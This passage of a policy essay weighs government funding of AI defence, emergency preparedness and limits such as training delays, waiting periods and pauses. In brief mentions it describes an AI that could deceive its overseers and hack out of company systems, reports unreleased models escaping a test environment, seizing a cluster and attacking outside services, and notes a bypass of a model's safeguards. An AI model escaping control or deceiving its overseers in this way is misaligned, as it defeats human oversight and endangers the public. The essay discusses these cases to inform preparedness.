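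The contract could instead require a year without a serious incident. By then newer models would probably have replaced the one under contract, and the lack of incidents might just be luck. Or a panel of experts could decide whether the model was safe. Experts disagree about this, so the company would not know what to build, and the losing side would have good reason to dispute the decision.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a future in which the US government takes direct control of developing AI that matches human abilities. The paper's first priority is for the project to keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people. A sensible project would have to do this, but it cannot promise a delivery date while it is still finding out how hard the problem is.

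A poor contract could also do harm. Trials would show that an Alzheimer's drug didn't work before the government had to pay for it, but under an AI safety contract, the government might pay for a system that passed its tests without being safe. Officials might then trust the system with more important work than they otherwise would.

The government can still separate out smaller pieces of work that it knows how to buy. Kraprayoon would match the type of funding to the maturity of the technology. Basic research would get small, quick grants from the National Science Foundation. Where researchers can agree on technical milestones, as with secure computing clusters for training large models, the government would promise to buy the result. DARPA and the foundation would lead a consortium of companies, universities and agencies. Kraprayoon thinks agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their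 existing AI research money.

The Institute for Progress wants a $250 million pilot on hidden sabotage in AI models, with some teams attacking the process by which companies train their models and others working on defences. A version of this pilot could score the defenders on the share of planted faults they find. If the attackers planted 20 hidden faults and the defenders found 15, the score would be 75%. The score would cover only the kinds of fault that people had thought of planting, but funders could compare it from one year to the next.

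### Races, power and neglected defences

A crash programme could make competition between countries more dangerous. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the race has already begun, citing Chinese plans to invest about $250 billion in infrastructure, adjusted for local prices. But a large American programme would give China a reason to spend more. Hammond argues that his project would ease competition between American companies, because they would share their plans and agree on safety rules. It would do much less to ease competition with China, and building models ahead of the industry could bring dangerous abilities sooner. Hammond accepts that risk because he expects such models to be built anyway and would rather they were first built under controlled conditions.

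Nevo's sprint is easier to defend on this point, since better security does not make a model more capable and makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing. Zelikow and colleagues would also start with defence. They think it is too early to decide how governments should sponsor the most advanced AI, but want governments to immediately build the capacity to assess the worst dangers.

Concentration of power is a more serious objection to a national AI project than it was to Operation Warp Speed. The vaccine programme moved fast partly because it left other bodies out of its decisions. That was tolerable because a vaccine gave the people in charge little power over anyone else. *America's Superintelligence Project* supports moving fast, but warns that existing checks and balances were not designed for the power that superintelligent AI could give its owners. Government-owned computing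 would protect against overmighty companies, as Hammond believes, but it would also give that power to whoever runs the government.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes annual reports to Congress and an independent review after three years. Three years is a normal interval for a federal agency, but the models tested at the start would be long out of date by then.

A programme might also entrench today's leading companies. Hammond's proposal would bring OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to develop safety rules, and would require every AI company under US jurisdiction to disclose its riskier research. Smaller rivals could reasonably fear that the rules would favour those three. Zelikow and colleagues argue that the government needs a competitive industry because it will depend on private firms for its own defence. Operation Warp Speed was in a better position because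 it had six companies to choose from and a regulator that none of them controlled.

Despite these objections, there is still a case for governments to pay for defence, because private companies will probably do too little of it. Nevo points out that if a foreign state hid a way into an American AI system for use in a future war, the company's profits would be unaffected in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. Kraprayoon adds that companies mostly fix the failures their customers notice.

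Suppose it costs $2 billion to secure a data centre, which saves the company an expected $500 million in losses and everyone else $5 billion. The company will not pay for it, although the total benefit far exceeds the cost. If the government covers the remaining $1.5 billion, the public gains more than three times what it spends. The same reasoning does not support subsidies for making AI more capable, because companies already have a strong incentive to do that.

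## Can governments gain time by preparing earlier or by slowing AI?

Governments could save weeks or months in an AI emergency by deciding in advance who will act, on what evidence and with what powers. They could also save some time by using AI in their own work. Slowing AI development would help too, but the voluntary slowdowns that Anthropic had announced by early December 2026 would probably gain only days or weeks.

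### Deciding before the emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could handle three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor, and a user who gets round a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

In the first scenario, a company's new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it and hack its way out of the company's computers. The company keeps using it because it fears that a less careful competitor will build something similar. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to contact, and officials who have heard of runaway AI progress consider other threats more urgent.

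Part of this has since happened. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to the Institute for Progress.

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations. Several would each remove a particular delay, though the second column here is a rough judgement:

| Measure | Delay it would remove |
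|---|---|
| Regular interviews with AI company staff, and inspectors inside the companies | The time between a company noticing a danger and the government hearing of it |
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | The time a worried employee spends looking for someone who understands |
| A permanent emergency unit, with clear duties for each agency | Arguments about who is in charge |
| Agreed triggers for emergency plans | Arguments about whether the evidence justifies acting |
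| Regular drills | Finding the faults in a plan during the emergency |

Legal authority and contracts that were already in place both saved time against Covid, though neither is among the ten. Congress had changed the law on emergency authorizations seven years earlier, and an existing Army contract let officials prepare 61 vaccine trial sites. The equivalent for AI might be advance contracts with security firms to test and install urgent fixes in hospitals and power stations.

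By late 2026, some of what Wasil and colleagues wanted existed, mostly because companies acted voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. He also credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

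In 2026, the Institute for Progress made 23 further recommendations about automated AI research, the use of AI to design and train better AI. Companies would have to report incidents and explain how they manage the risks, so officials would notice problems sooner. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, would get at least $84 million a year, compared with $10 million in mid-2025. It would also advise senior officials directly, so its warnings would not have to pass through several layers of management.

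Some other recommendations would prepare for the slowest step, which is agreement between countries. A government is unlikely to accept a limit on AI research if it can't check that its rivals are complying. The institute therefore wants work on verification technology to start now, with prize competitions, shared test hardware and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its computers are doing. Waiting for a treaty before developing these tools would add the development time to the negotiating time.

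The institute also proposes that officials decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences or ordinary products. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on what to do if it reaches a given threshold. Choosing the thresholds is difficult because companies hold most of the data.

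Preparation of this kind is cheap. Early forecasts implied that Covid would cost the United States $26 billion a day. At that rate, spending $84 million a year would pay for itself if it shortened one such emergency by a day every 300 years. Nobody knows whether an AI emergency would cost as much, but the spending would be worthwhile even if the estimate were far too high.

The main problem with preparing earlier is that governments may prepare for the wrong emergency or ignore their own plans. The Congo's clinics had machines that could detect Ebola, but not the species that broke out in 2026. Operation Warp Speed gave no formal role to the body Congress had created to coordinate responses to biological threats. The Institute for Progress partly addresses this problem by choosing measures that would be useful even if automated AI research never became dangerous, such as stronger defences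 against cyberattacks and disease.

There may also be little time left to prepare. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while a simple forecast by the research organisation METR puts 99% automation at 2032. A law proposed in December 2026 would come into force in March 2030 if it took as long as the EU's AI Act. Measures that agencies can take under existing law are therefore more promising for the next two years.

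### Using AI to speed up government

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in using AI, and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond effectively to the dangers of AI. For example, attackers who use AI to find software flaws will outpace officials who sort reports of those flaws by hand.

AI could shorten part of nearly every step that a government takes, but rarely the whole step:

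| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Reading incident reports and computer logs | Getting companies to hand them over |
| Deciding | Comparing options and drafting legal text | Winning votes and settling disputes |
| Testing a vaccine | Designing the trial and analysing the results | Waiting for volunteers to catch the disease |
| Approval | Checking documents for gaps and errors | Getting new data when something is missing |
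| Delivery | Forecasting demand and planning routes | Hiring staff and winning people's trust |

When AI speeds up only some of the steps in making a rule, the other steps soon account for most of the time. Suppose a new rule takes 20 months, of which officials spend 8 on reading and drafting and 12 on consultation and negotiation. If AI makes the reading and drafting ten times faster, the rule still takes 12.8 months. Making them a hundred times faster would save only about three more weeks.

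Federal agencies report that their use of AI is growing quickly. GAO found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and that their uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose ninefold. Agencies also told GAO that they had trouble complying with federal policies while keeping up with the technology. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that adoption has sped up in recent years but that a few large agencies still account for most of the use.

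These counts are weak evidence of time saved, because a small chatbot trial adds as much to the total as a system that handles thousands of cases a day. The 2024 figures also predate today's most useful models. Agencies are still working out how to buy AI, too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones, which suggests that many have not been doing so.

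Teams of AI experts could be kept ready outside government for agencies to borrow in a crisis. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* objected that agencies would still need several levels of approval, a procurement process and training for existing staff to adopt what the outsiders had prepared, and that these steps are what make adoption slow. The objection is right about unfamiliar tools, so agencies should approve these tools and practise with them beforehand.

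Hurried adoption also has risks. By mid-November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration was using an AI tool to manage air traffic in all 22 of its route centres, according to Thakker (2026), in *FAA SMART AI Nationwide*. Departures were halted nationwide on 13 November. The tool's maker denies that the tool caused the halt, and there is no clear evidence that it did. But Terpstra (2026), in *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control*, reports that for months before a failure forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights, people had warned that the agency was upgrading its technology too fast and with too little coordination.

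A more serious objection is that AI could weaken the checks on government power. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, points out that governments will use AI in the armed forces, surveillance and policing, where existing checks are already weak. An official who thinks an order is illegal can refuse it or delay carrying it out, but if AI does that official's job, nobody is left to do so. Some of government's slowness is therefore worth keeping. AI that sorts reports of software flaws raises few such worries and would be a sensible place to start.

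### Why a six-week delay may gain only three days

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development.

On 30 November Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. No security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

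The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median was only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The two figures differ because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its scientists can keep improving their methods with the current model's help and use whatever they find when the run begins in January. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them during those six weeks.

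That loss can be small. Suppose the new model would make research 7% faster than the current one does. Work that takes researchers 42 days with the current model would take 42 ÷ 1.07, or about 39 days, with the new one, so after 42 days without it they are about three days behind. The 7% is invented, but the loss stays small as long as each model is only a little more useful than the last.

Improvements also accumulate while companies wait to train their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover call this an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). When the limit ends, a company can apply all the improvements at once and catch up quickly.

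The six weeks are still useful for some jobs. If engineers need until January to secure their servers, the delay means there is no new model to steal before then. The delay also puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But a government trying to build a testing centre before dangerous capabilities arrive gains hardly any time from the delay, and none if another company develops them first.

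Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Evaluators inside the company could answer this, which is a good reason for the law to require such evaluators.

### Waiting periods and other limits

Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. The estimates below assume that companies wait after every new model:

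| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3½ to 5 months (60–90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

The last row comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The paper also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its agreement with Lifland is not independent support. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

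A 14-day wait can gain more time than the six-week wait did because it applies to each new model, and later models should speed up research more. If a new model made research 30% faster, waiting 14 days to use it would delay research by about 3.2 days (14 − 14/1.3). Waiting 14 days for each of ten such models in a row would delay research by about a month.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how to enforce such a delay. The waiting period starts when the company sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the period ends, staff may use that version only for safety testing. The auditor can allow earlier use in an emergency, for instance if a newly trained model could stop a harmful one.

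These delays are short compared with what Amodei hoped for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should slow their progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and Gould and Bostock quote him as wanting "even an extra year or two". Their figure of 126 days is about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

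In four months, a government that was already prepared could test a model thoroughly or warn hospitals about a new kind of attack. But Britain needed six months to set up its testing institute, and the EU needed 39 months to bring its AI Act into force.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another kind of limit. Companies would agree not to push pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage of training, such as how to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore keep improving its models without crossing the limit.

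Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but might still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be worth having, preferably with restrictions on research into better training methods. Those restrictions would reduce the overhang.

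### Pauses and bans

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is far shorter than that. An American pause would show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

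Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits. But he thinks the United States can still take precautions, because it has enough of a lead over China and has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

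Competition with China is the strongest objection to a long national pause. It is a much weaker objection to a 60-day wait, which would delay American models by a few months at most. But American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so repeated or longer waits could use up that lead.

Critics also disagree about whether AI development would ever restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), wolajacy argues that progress depends on a wave of investment, which would be hard to revive once investors lost confidence. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), KatjaGrace thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. This is persuasive for a pause of a year or two, because the chips, the published research and most of the researchers would still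 be there. She also thinks too little regulation is far more dangerous than too much.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) objects that the ban would cover systems people already use.

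That objection points to a real difficulty, because lawmakers who ban something that does not exist yet have to describe its early forms. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. But companies have for years used AI for work that Amodei calls mundane, such as writing code that filters training data, so lawmakers would have to define where such work ends and dangerous self-improvement begins. A waiting period doesn't require a list of forbidden activities, though someone still has to decide which models are capable enough to require one.

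The Institute for Progress worries more about bans that a frightened public might demand. Its example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow risky research but also take away computing power that people could use to solve other problems.

### Will governments act before a disaster?

Some people expect gradual AI progress to be safer because governments would see smaller failures first and learn from them. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, cited Covid as a reason to doubt this. Many governments had made little use of their experience with earlier epidemics, and they responded slowly even to clear warnings. Sammy Martin has argued, more hopefully, that people react strongly once a danger is obvious.

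The response to Covid supports both views. Governments that had hesitated in February 2020 closed schools and borders in March, and within months the United States was paying for vaccine factories. But a strong reaction can come too late. If infections double every three days, they grow about 25-fold while a government waits two weeks for certainty. Martin's argument is therefore more reassuring about harms that build up slowly, such as job losses, than about a cyberattack or an engineered virus.

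Governments sometimes act on a warning alone. In June 2026, American officials forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline after learning of a way around its safeguards, before any known disaster. American states have also passed AI laws ahead of Congress, and Amodei wants any federal law to let them go further in most areas. Each of these actions could be taken by one government without the agreement of others.

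International rules are harder. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on them may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. The Pandemic Agreement partly supports this. Countries agreed to negotiate it only once Covid had begun, but it was still not in force nearly seven years after the virus appeared.

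Governments' will to act after a crisis may not last long. They could agree on limits to AI research much faster if engineers had already built and tested a way to check what happens inside a data centre. If that work began only after the crisis, the public might lose interest before it was finished.
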